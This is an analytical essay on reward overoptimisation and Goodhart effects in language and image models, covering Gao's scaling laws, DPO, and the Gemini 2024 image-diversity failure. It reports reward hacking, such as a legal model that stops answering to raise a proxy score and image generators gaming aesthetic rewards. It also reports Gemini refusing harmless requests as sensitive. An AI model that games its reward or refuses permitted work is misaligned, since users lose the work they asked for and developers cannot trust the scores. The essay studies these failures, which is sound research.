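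The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then ran the experiment up to 60,000, so the later points tested its predictions. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several others, and they acknowledge that it can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

### More data and larger reward models

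Larger proxies gave higher peaks and slower declines. In reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fit every proxy size, and only $\beta$ changed. At $d = 1$ the logarithm is zero, so the formula gives the same gold score for a tiny proxy and a large one. A developer who tuned against both would therefore see little difference between them early in tuning.

Quality peaked at almost the same KL for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, though the larger model started from a higher score and gained less from tuning.

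More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Reward models trained on fewer hardly did better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't change the gold score, while using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Suppose the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they prove that

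$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

however cleverly the developer uses the comparisons. The data term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ bear on the prompt at hand, and they reveal nothing about any other answer. The best of $m$ normally distributed values exceeds the average by only about $\sqrt{2 \log m}$ standard deviations. Whichever term is smaller sets the limit, so it makes sense to let $K$ grow in step with $\log(pM)$. Twice as many comparisons then justify about 0.7 nats more optimisation, or roughly twice as many drafts in best-of-n sampling.

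To test this, Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and a number of comparisons, $M$, between 600 and 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.571 for a straight line in $M$. But plain $\log M$ reached 0.990, a statistically indistinguishable fit. The square root fitted better for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. Either way, the returns diminish steeply. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 per cent. These fits describe the peak's height, and the advice about where to stop tuning rests more on the theory.

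A reward model that does better on held-out comparisons isn't always a safer target for tuning, although Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that better scores make it safer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes newer reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. On validation tests, these beat models that answer directly, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses once developers use them to tune a model.

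### What a gold model can't show

The main limit of all these experiments is that they use a gold model in place of a person. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n sampling with a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Drafts | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
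| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The tornado answer is overoptimisation as the experiment defines it. The pothole answer is more awkward because the gold model scored it above the sponge answer, and most people would call the sponge answer right. A human judge would say that quality on this question peaked at ten drafts, but the gold score was highest at 30,000. The fitted curves average over many questions, which reduces noise but can't remove an error that the gold model makes consistently.

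In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model and the proxies share an architecture, so they may miss the same flaws. If so, the experiment understates the problem. The labels were also unusually clean, since they always matched the gold model's scores. Gao and colleagues saw similar-looking curves in one other setting, a system that answers questions using web pages.

According to Lambert, Anthropic measured overoptimisation by splitting its human preference data in half, training a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, tuning against one and scoring the results with both. This reveals errors that the two reward models don't share. But if labellers in both halves tend to favour long answers, both models will reward length and the test won't detect the problem.

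Quality also does not follow the same curve in every case. Wang and colleagues call the eventual fall "a structural guarantee" of optimising a simplified objective, which is too strong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a proxy equals true quality plus a constant. The proxy gives every answer the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. The same paper cites work by Khalaf and colleagues on best-of-n and similar methods, in which quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

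A proxy can also fail without a gradual increase in pressure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a case from Wahi (2026) in which one altered prompt raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by mimicking vocabulary, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

### Tuning without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the language model on the preference pairs directly. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair, with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, training tries to increase

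$$\lambda \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The tuned model should favour the preferred answer over the rejected one by more than the reference model did. A smaller $\lambda$ lets the model move further from the reference.

Tuning too far can lower quality even without a reward model, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of $\lambda$. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. With all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Models with a loose constraint often did best a quarter of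 the way through their first pass over the data, then got worse.

This happens partly because the formula depends only on the difference between two answers. Training can increase that difference while making both answers less probable, as long as the rejected one loses more. The lost probability must go to answers outside the dataset, which no labeller has compared. Rafailov and colleagues observed that preferred answers became less probable during training. Performance still improved at first, then declined as the probability of those answers kept falling.

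They also fitted Gao's reinforcement learning formula to the win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in $d$, which is the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, fit about as well. The data therefore support the rise and fall but don't settle which formula describes it.

The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. Gao found that the size of the language model hardly affects where quality peaks, but that larger reward models hold up better. In direct methods the same network serves as both, so the two studies need not conflict. Among models of the same size, accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones had no clear relation to the win rate. This is more worrying for a developer, who could not have detected the decline from the numbers that training already produces. The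 study uses GPT-4 as a stand-in for human readers, so it shares the main limitation of Gao's.

### Image generators

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tuned the image generator Janus-Pro against several automatic scores, including those from HPS, a reward model trained to predict which images people prefer; an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; and a model that assesses whether the picture matches the prompt.

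Each reward improved the scores it targeted but lowered others. Training on HPS produced vivid, over-saturated pictures that fit their prompts less well, and the scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or the prompt-matching model produced plain scenes with the requested object in the middle, which scored lower for beauty. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the pictures were still over-saturated.

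Under every reward, the generator also drew duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, one normal and one with such a defect, using people's judgements as the standard. HPS was higher for the normal image in 108 pairs, just over half. A widely used aesthetic score was higher for the defective image in 118. The object detector gave equal scores in 143 pairs, which is unsurprising, since a chair with five legs is still recognisable as a chair. In effect, the rewards did not measure anatomy or geometry, so the generator could neglect both without lowering its reward.

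*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking in image generation as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse. The training curves are indirect evidence of this, because they show automatic scores disagreeing with one another rather than with people's judgments. Tuning introduced new defects and improved the generators less than it could have, but on a separate benchmark, WISE, every tuned generator still outscored the untuned Janus-Pro on realism, beauty and consistency with the prompt. The realism score rose from 0.36 to between 0.41 and 0.48.

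### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used a crude proxy, which makes the cause of the failure easier to trace. They tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 476 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The reward depended on the number of citations (weight 1.0), legal terms (0.7) and words (0.3). They instructed the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward did not depend on whether it did so or whether the answer was right.

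During training, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7. On 320 fresh questions, the results were as follows.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Questions answered in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of those given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |

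Sahoo and Shenk also recorded a true reward, without training on it, which was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Its average stayed flat, near zero, even as correct answers collapsed, because wrong answers fell too. Before tuning, 50 per cent of answers were right and 40 per cent wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards, about 7 per cent were right and 4 per cent wrong, for an average of 0.03. A developer watching this average would have seen almost no change.

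The model learned to abstain because the proxy gave no credit for answering. Sahoo and Shenk prove that if a response can contain the same citations, jargon and length with or without a final "Yes" or "No", then leaving the answer out never lowers the proxy reward. This alone would not favor abstention, but the proxy also gave short answers low scores. In one example, the untuned model correctly replied "Answer: Yes" to a question about a contract clause. A reply like that scores about −1.1, while the average response in the second half of training scored about +1.0. After tuning, the model wrote 203 words explaining the clause and never answered the question.

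The length limit contributed to the same effect. Sahoo and Shenk cut every response off at 256 tokens (the word fragments that language models write in), or about 193 words on average. The reward for length kept rising until about 308 words, so responses grew until they hit the limit and lost the answer, which had to come last.

It is therefore unclear whether the model learned to avoid committing itself or ran out of room. Sahoo and Shenk have not rerun the tuned model with a higher limit, which would help to distinguish the two. The results also don't show that the model kept its legal reasoning ability. The 65.7 per cent figure is based on about 35 answers, and on a smaller test set only one of the five answers it gave was right. Its accuracy was close to chance even before tuning. The experiment was a single training run with one hand-built reward, so the size of the effect may differ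 in other cases.

The early part of the run also doesn't look like Gao's curve. On the smaller test set of 84 questions, accuracy was 50 per cent after 15 of the 476 training steps, 44 per cent after 30 and 33 per cent after 45. There is no initial improvement at these checkpoints, which fits the case in which quality falls from the start, as expected from a reward that never depended on the answer.

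## How did tuning Gemini to show a range of people go wrong?

Sahoo and Shenk could trace their legal model's failure because they had written its reward. Google's Gemini in February 2024 is the best-known public case of overshoot. Its failure is harder to trace because Google published neither the objective it tuned towards nor the data it used, though the problem it was trying to correct is much clearer.

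Image generators learn from captioned pictures collected from the web, largely from American and European sites, and they tend to reproduce the most common associations in them. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) cites the newspaper's earlier tests of Stable Diffusion XL, an open-source generator. When asked for a person receiving social services, the generator drew only non-white people, most of them dark-skinned, although 63 per cent of food stamp recipients in the United States were white. In *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024), Baum and Villasenor asked OpenAI's DALL·E 3 for "a successful person" twenty times, and every picture appeared to show a young white man.

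Developers can rebalance the training data or steer the finished model. Changing the data can have side effects. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that after the company filtered graphic images out of the training data, models sometimes drew more men and fewer women. Women had been over-represented in the sexual images that the filter caught, so removing those images made a stereotype worse until OpenAI corrected for it.

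### The precedent at OpenAI

In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for making the model's images of people more diverse. It applies when a prompt describes a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. If that figure compares two shares of users, at most about 8 per cent said so before the change, because the later share cannot exceed 100 per cent. The proxy, perceived diversity, therefore rose a great deal, but the post gives no figure for whether the images still matched the prompts.

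The post doesn't explain how the technique worked either, but users soon found a prompt that revealed it. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and got an image of a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". The software had apparently added the word to the end of his prompt, which the image model then painted on the sign. An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that the system added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, with weights based on the world's population.

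This rule exempted any prompt that already specified race or gender. As OpenAI described it, the exemption depended on the user's words, not on the facts. "A firefighter", "a pope" and "a German soldier in 1943" all leave race and gender unstated, even though the Catholic Church bars women from being pope. Read literally, the rule would add demographic terms to all three prompts. For the pope and the soldier, that would be over-diversification, which means varying a demographic attribute that the prompt or the facts have already fixed.

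OpenAI kept the approach for DALL·E 3, where the language model GPT-4 rewrites the prompts. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a report on the model's risks and safeguards, acknowledges that early versions added too much, sometimes putting people into scenes that had none or giving human characteristics to things that weren't human. The released version could also add too little. Baum and Villasenor found that the prompt "a group of rich people" often triggered a request for a "diverse group", while "rich people" did not.

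### The images and the pause

Google added image generation to Gemini, its chatbot formerly called Bard, at the start of February 2024. The company's main account of what followed is *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that Google had built the feature on a separate image model, Imagen 2. Some later papers say Imagen 3, but Google didn't bring that model to Gemini until August.

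Within three weeks, users were posting historically inaccurate pictures. One widely shared post appeared to show Gemini answering a request for a Founding Father of America with pictures of four men in colonial-era clothes, none of them white. The same account posted pictures of an Indian woman and a Black man as popes. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reproduced results for a German soldier of 1943 and a "historically accurate" medieval British king, and described multiracial Nazis and kings of unlikely origins.

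On 21 February Google said that showing a wide range of people was generally good but was "missing the mark here". The next day it stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Raghavan gave his explanation on 23 February, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to staff on 27 February. Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024) prints his memo, which also covers Gemini's text answers. Pichai promised new product guidelines, better launch procedures and more testing, and reported "substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts" without giving figures.

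Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected the feature back within weeks. Six months later, in August, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that images of people would return with Imagen 3, first for paying subscribers and in English. Gemini would still not produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, depictions of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reported that free users got access later.

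Nobody outside Google knows how often the faults occurred, because users posted the results that surprised them and no one took a random sample of requests. Before the pause, a Washington Post reporter asked for pictures of an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and other ordinary subjects, and Gemini produced white people, so claims that it could not draw white people at all were too strong. Some of the pictures were less absurd than critics supposed. The Washington Post pointed out that several likely candidates for the papacy were Black men from African countries, and that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain.

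### Two faults

Raghavan said two things went wrong. Google's tuning to make Gemini show a range of people "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a ...". Over time, the model also became "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

The historical pictures went wrong because the tuning lacked exceptions, while the excess caution appeared when people asked for white subjects. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports that a request for a "glamour shot" of a couple worked if the couple was Chinese, Jewish or South African but not if it was white. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* recounts that when Fox News Digital asked for a picture of a white person, Gemini replied that the request "reinforces harmful stereotypes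 and generalizations about people based on their race".

A single proxy is unlikely to account for both faults, because refusing to make a picture does nothing to increase the range of people shown. The caution probably came from another part of the tuning. Raghavan lists several things that Google wanted to prevent, including violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people, but he doesn't connect any of them to the refusals. He gives "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a request that should work. An exemption for prompts that name a race would have stopped Gemini from varying the veterinarian's race, but not from refusing the request.

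### What Google did to the prompts

"Tuning" in Google's post could mean further training, a standing instruction or both. Most outside commentators think Gemini rewrote users' prompts. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* says the chatbot took a request, added its own interpretation and sent the result to Imagen 2. Ars Technica inferred that Gemini inserted terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" into prompts. Users also reported that the trick with the sign worked on Gemini, though their screenshots are hard to verify.

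The most specific evidence is a text that Conor Grogan, a crypto investor, got Gemini to produce. The Guardian's *‘We definitely messed up’* (2024) quotes its instruction to "explicitly specify different genders and ethnicities terms if I forgot to do so" and its wish that "all groups are represented equally". The Guardian warns that Gemini could have made the text up. If it is genuine, the condition "if I forgot to do so" had the same gap as OpenAI's, because it would also cover a request for a soldier of 1943 that didn't give an ethnicity. Equal representation of all groups would also be a stronger target than OpenAI's population weights.

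Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, told the Washington Post that Google might have added randomly chosen ethnic terms to prompts. Alternatively, she said, Gemini might have generated, for example, ten images per request, ranked them by skin tone and displayed the top four. This second method would be a form of best-of-n sampling, with skin tone as the score.

Ranking can only promote pictures that the image model already draws. If one draft in a hundred of a Founding Father shows a non-white man, the chance that ten drafts include at least four such men is about two in a million. If the software instead adds one of five ethnic terms, including "white", to each image with equal probability, the chance that none of the four images shows a white man is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a much more varied image model would narrow the gap. But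 one of the four men in the viral post was a Native American in a traditional headdress, which looks more like the result of an added word than of sorting by skin tone.

None of this rules out further training. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini Anti-Whiteness Disaster Is a Cautionary Tale About... Gaming?* assumes that Google used both human feedback and a standing instruction. Training would more naturally explain the refusals, but Google has not confirmed either.

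### Goodhart's law or a badly scoped instruction?

Google may have overoptimised Gemini, or it may have given it a badly scoped instruction, like the one about vivid colour that spoils a charcoal sketch. And some of Gemini's mistakes could simply have been mistakes, since image generators also get things wrong when nobody has tuned them towards anything. Three tests help to distinguish these cases:

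- An independent measure of the true goal falls as the proxy rises.
- More tuning produces more of the fault.
- Restoring the missing condition removes the fault.

Gao and colleagues could apply the first of these because their gold model scored answers throughout tuning. Google released no comparable measure of accuracy. An untuned Imagen 2 would probably have drawn German soldiers of 1943 as white men, so tuning very likely increased variety and reduced accuracy on that prompt. Users' average satisfaction could still rise with variety if, for example, the added variety improved the picture for 30 requests in a hundred and spoiled it for 2. A developer would then find the problem only by scoring historical requests separately.

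Raghavan's remark that the model grew more cautious "over time" is the closest evidence linking the amount of tuning to the amount of fault. It resembles the pattern Goodhart's law would predict, in which refusals first prevent harmful images and then spread to harmless requests. However, he doesn't say what changed during that time or whether anyone measured it. Hassabis, quoted in Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024), said that Google had applied a well-intended feature "too bluntly", which could mean too strongly or too broadly.

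In the historical pictures, errors would increase with the strength of the tuning. If software rewrote half as many prompts, there would be roughly half as many inaccurate pictures of soldiers. But accuracy would fall from the start, rather than rising to a peak first as it does in overoptimisation, because even the first word added to a prompt would be wrong.

Google left out an exception for historical prompts. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, said that Google would keep showing a range of people for open-ended prompts and would tune further for historical ones, which have "more nuance". Ars Technica likewise suggested an instruction not to insert diversity when the subject is historical. If Google had added that exception and changed nothing else, a fall in the number of false pictures would have been good evidence that the missing exception caused them. Instead, Google switched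 the feature off and brought it back six months later with a new image model, new evaluation sets, more adversarial testing and a limited group of users, so any improvement could have come from any of these changes. The delay might mean that the exception was hard to get right, but Google could have had other reasons to wait.

On this evidence, the historical pictures are better described as the result of a badly scoped instruction. Goodhart's law applies only in its original, broad sense. Pictures that show a range of people are better when users ask for someone walking a dog, but a developer who relies on that relationship for every request will find that it breaks down when users ask for popes and kings. The refusals could be a case of overoptimisation, but that depends almost entirely on what "over time" means.

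The Algorithmic Bridge calls the episode specification gaming, a term for behaviour that satisfies the wording of an objective without achieving what its designer intended. The definition fits, but "gaming" suggests a search for loopholes, and if Google's instruction resembled the one Grogan obtained, Gemini only had to follow it.

### Testing, culture and missing variables

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin blamed the failure mostly on a lack of thorough testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*). Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told the Guardian that competition with OpenAI had led Google to release Gemini before evaluating it fully. The Algorithmic Bridge objects that no company can test every prompt users might enter. That is true, but popes and Founding Fathers are well-known subjects, and testing a short list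 of historical requests would probably have exposed the problem. Poor testing explains why the fault reached users, but not why Gemini had it in the first place.

In Time, Mitchell traces the failure back to the design stage. She argues that developers should list the foreseeable uses of a system and work out what should happen in each, and that Google instead took a "one size fits all" approach. The team anticipated that Gemini might show too many white people, an obvious embarrassment, but not that users would ask for historically white groups. This agrees closely with Raghavan's account. Mitchell also suggests that the people best able to foresee such uses lacked influence at Google, but she describes this as a guess. She also has a history with the company, which fired her.

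Others blame Google's culture. *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024) quotes former employees who say that the company put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of excellence. *inside the DEI hivemind that led to gemini's disaster* (Solana, 2024) cites interviews with employees, and Solana claims that Google knew before launch that these priorities had harmed Gemini's performance. If so, Google found the problem and released the model anyway, and weak testing would not explain the failure. Solana writes for a partisan outlet, and Google's public statements don't support the claim.

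A company's culture can affect which proxy its developers choose and which objections they think to raise. Culture doesn't explain the historical pictures well, because an instruction like the one Grogan obtained would produce them whatever its author believed. It may better explain the refusals, since a neutral wish for variety gives no reason to draw a Chinese couple and refuse a white one. The training examples or instructions may have reflected somebody's lopsided judgement about which requests were sensitive. But that person need not have intended to exclude white people. Semafor's Reed Albergotti, who saw the episode as a technical error in tuning, thought nobody at Google had set out to produce these results.

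Mitchell and the Algorithmic Bridge both favor fixing the training data. Better data would reduce the need to correct a model's defaults afterwards, but developers would still have to decide what a correction should do when a user asks for a medieval king. Changing the data can also distort a model in ways developers don't expect, as happened with OpenAI's filter.

A more general objection is that Goodhart's law explains nothing here. On this view, Google wanted both accuracy and variety but specified only variety, so it should have named every quality it cared about. This objection has some merit. Adding a sentence about historical subjects might have prevented most of the pictures that embarrassed the company, and Google didn't need a theory of optimisation to write one.

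But naming a quality doesn't provide a way to measure it. To apply an exception for historical accuracy, software has to identify which requests it covers and which depictions fit the facts. A Viking in Britain need not always be white, so a rule that switches variety off would also introduce errors. Baum and Villasenor say that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should reflect the people who typically live in each city. Neither prompt mentions ethnicity or history, and the right mix is different for each.

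## Can an image generator be made more diverse without falsifying history?

An image generator's default pictures aren't necessarily accurate. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) examined 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations from four generations of Stable Diffusion. Men appeared in 76.4 per cent of them, and even in 57.6 per cent of those for historically female occupations. Women's share of the images averaged 20 to 46 percentage points below their share of the American workforce. Newer models weren't reliably better, as SDXL was more skewed than both SD 3 Medium and the older SD 1.5.

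Google's image generator now has the opposite fault to the one that embarrassed the company. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for "a person", "someone" and two similar subjects, 400 times each. Over 96 per cent of the people in the pictures were white. Gemini drew mostly women and GPT mostly men. Balestri used the companies' APIs, so results in the consumer apps may differ.

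For most occupations, then, more variety would also make the pictures more accurate. The difficulty is getting it there without also getting female popes.

### What a diversity prompt does to a historical scene

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic measurement of the problem in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case names a historical event and a class of people who took part in it. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o proposed the events, then used passages retrieved from Wikipedia to label which groups had taken part and which was the largest. Two people checked 130 cases and found about 93 per cent of the labels correct.

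Wan and colleagues prompted DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to generate the faces of representative participants, using a plain prompt and each of two diversity prompts from earlier research. One diversity prompt requested people from diverse racial or gender groups. The other stated that anyone could be a participant regardless of race or gender. The FairFace classifier detected the faces in each picture and assigned each to one of seven racial groups and one of two genders.

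Two of the four metrics matter most here. For race, with seven possible groups, they are

$$\text{accuracy on groups present} = \frac{\text{groups rightly shown} + \text{groups rightly left out}}{7}$$

$$\text{excess diversity} = \frac{\text{groups shown} - \text{groups that took part}}{7}$$

and both are averages over all the images. Suppose that everyone at an event was white, and the picture shows three white men, a Black man and an East Asian man. The picture is right to include white people and right to leave out four other groups, so its accuracy is 5/7, or 71 per cent. It shows three groups where history had one, so excess diversity is 2/7, or 29 per cent. A third metric checks only the largest group, and this picture would get full marks on it. The fourth is an F1 score, which combines wrongly included and wrongly omitted groups.

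Both diversity prompts made DALL·E 3 less accurate about race. Its accuracy about which racial groups were present fell from 64.90 per cent to 56.63 per cent with the "diverse groups" prompt and 56.39 per cent with the "irrespective" prompt. On average, a picture was wrong about roughly two and a half of the seven groups without the prompts and three with either one. Excess diversity rose from 18.98 per cent to 28.44 and 31.01 per cent. Stable Diffusion's accuracy also fell, from 63.70 per cent to 58.56 and 60.79 per cent.

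This independent measure of accuracy, which falls as variety rises, is the kind of evidence that was missing for Gemini. Averaged over both prompts, DALL·E 3's pictures became more racially varied in 54.7 per cent of cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8 per cent of those. In the rest, the added variety did not measurably reduce accuracy.

Wan and colleagues' headline figure, a 181.66 per cent increase in divergence from the historical level of diversity, is less reliable than the race results. It averages four percentage increases for DALL·E 3, and the two for gender each exceed 300 per cent because they start from a low base of 5.22. One of those two also comes from a row identical for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion in all four metrics, which looks like a copying error.

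The poor results for plain prompts are also odd. OpenAI has GPT-4 rewrite DALL·E 3's prompts, which may already have added some diversity, but Stable Diffusion has no such rewriting and scored about the same. Some of the errors probably come from FairFace, the classifier. If it has a 5 per cent chance of misreading each face, a picture of ten faces has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one misreading, which can be enough to add a group that isn't there. Such errors affect pictures from every prompt, so the differences in score between prompts are more reliable than the scores themselves.

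### Putting the facts back

Wan and colleagues then tried to repair the damage while keeping the diversity prompt, testing three additions on DALL·E 3. In the first, a language model reasoned step by step about the request before the image model drew it. In the second, the language model first wrote down what it knew about the people involved. In the third, software retrieved passages from Wikipedia, and the language model turned them into instructions about who should appear. The results for race were as follows.

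| What DALL·E 3 received | Accuracy, "diverse groups" | Excess diversity, "diverse groups" | Accuracy, "irrespective" | Excess diversity, "irrespective" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity prompt alone | 56.63% | 28.44% | 56.39% | 31.01% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 64.81% | 21.08% | 62.92% | 23.51% |
| With recalled facts | 66.09% | 21.95% | 60.89% | 26.28% |
| With retrieved facts | 68.55% | 14.95% | 69.46% | 14.40% |

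Adding retrieved facts more than reversed the damage, giving better results than the plain prompt, which had scored only 64.90 per cent for accuracy and 18.98 per cent for excess diversity. Reasoning alone was less reliable. The language model sometimes identified that only men had taken part in an event, but still planned to add women because the diversity prompt called for variety.

Part of retrieval's success comes from how the test was built. Wan and colleagues searched Wikipedia in the same way for the repair as for the benchmark's labels, and used GPT-4o to interpret the passages both times. The repair therefore received information close to the labels it was scored against, and if GPT-4o misread a passage in the same way twice, the mistake would count as a correct answer. The result shows that DALL·E 3 can follow the facts when it receives them, even alongside a conflicting instruction,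 but not how often a deployed system would find the right facts.

The benchmark also does not show that the repaired system still varies its pictures when it should. All 756 cases are historical, so a generator that ignored every request for diversity could do well. A fair test also needs prompts such as "a farmer", for which variety is appropriate.

### Measuring too much and too little together

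Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested both kinds of prompt with DivBench, a benchmark of 60 prompts. Twenty leave race and gender open ("farmer", "CEO"), twenty fix gender ("pope", "actress") and twenty fix race ("Maasai person", "samurai"). They generated 100 images for each prompt with each of nine models, and used Llava, a model that answers questions about pictures, to classify the people in them.

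The two main scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct attributes shown}}{\text{all attributes shown}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct attributes shown}}{\text{all attributes that should appear}}$$

Low precision means over-diversification, and low recall means too little variety. Suppose a generator draws popes as both men and women. Only one of the two genders it shows is correct, so precision is 1/2. The one gender that should appear does appear, so recall is 1. If the generator draws CEOs only as men, everything it shows is correct, so precision is 1, but it shows only one of the two genders that should appear, so recall is 1/2.

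The combined score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is 2/3 in both examples. It therefore treats a female pope and an all-male set of CEOs as equally serious errors, which is a choice, not a fact about users. The formulas also ignore how often each attribute appears. If one picture is enough for an attribute to count, a generator that draws 99 male CEOs and one female CEO gets full recall.

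Nearly all the models had high precision, but many had low recall. The models with too little variety included several versions of Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 3 and Imagen 3, which Google used to bring back Gemini's pictures of people. Only Adobe's Firefly showed a marked tendency to over-diversify, but it still had the highest combined score because it did much better than the others on open prompts.

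A model can have high precision without understanding history, because a generator that draws men for almost everything will draw male popes too. Friedrich and colleagues also noticed that models did better when the prompt stated the attribute, as "firewoman" does, than when they had to infer it, as with "pope".

Friedrich and colleagues then tried three ways of adding variety to Stable Diffusion 3.5. The simplest steered each picture towards a randomly chosen gender or race, regardless of the prompt. For the other two, they first asked the language model Llama 3 several times which genders and races fit the subject, and took the majority answer. One method used that answer to decide where to steer the picture, while the other added suitable attributes to the prompt.

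Random steering increased variety but lowered precision. Steering with Llama's answers avoided most of that loss, and prompt rewriting had the best precision, recall and F1, ahead of both Firefly and the unmodified model. The two kinds of steering added variety in the same way and differed only in the check on context, so comparing them isolates the effect of that check. Google's repair of Gemini allowed no such comparison. If Gemini was also rewriting prompts, as most commentators think, the lack of a context check probably mattered more than the method of adding variety.

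Friedrich and colleagues used only sixty prompts, deliberately choosing depth over breadth. "Pope" and "samurai" should also be easy cases for a language model. Real users will ask for minor officials in obscure courts, about whom Llama may have little information.

### Changing the model's internals

A developer can also add variety after the image model has received the prompt. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, work on the embedding, the list of numbers into which the system converts a prompt before it draws anything. They start with prompts that name a group, such as "a lady playing computer", and work out how the embeddings of different groups differ. They then look for a projection $P$ that solves

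$$\min_{P^\top P = I}\; -\operatorname{Tr}(P^\top \Sigma P) + \lambda \lVert BP \rVert^2$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes how the embeddings vary and $B$ holds the average direction of each group. The first term helps preserve the content of prompts, the second helps remove whatever separates the groups, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Used alone, this method can produce oddly neutral people, so Fu and colleagues add random noise along the group directions.

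They tested the method on 100 occupations. Their fairness score for gender is twice the share of the less common gender, so it is 1 when men and women appear equally often. It rose from 0.167 to 0.560, so the less common gender went from about 8 per cent to 28 per cent of the people shown. The match between picture and prompt fell slightly, from 0.785 to 0.771, and image quality fell from 0.574 to 0.541. Prompts written by hand to cover both genders evenly scored higher on fairness, at 0.732.

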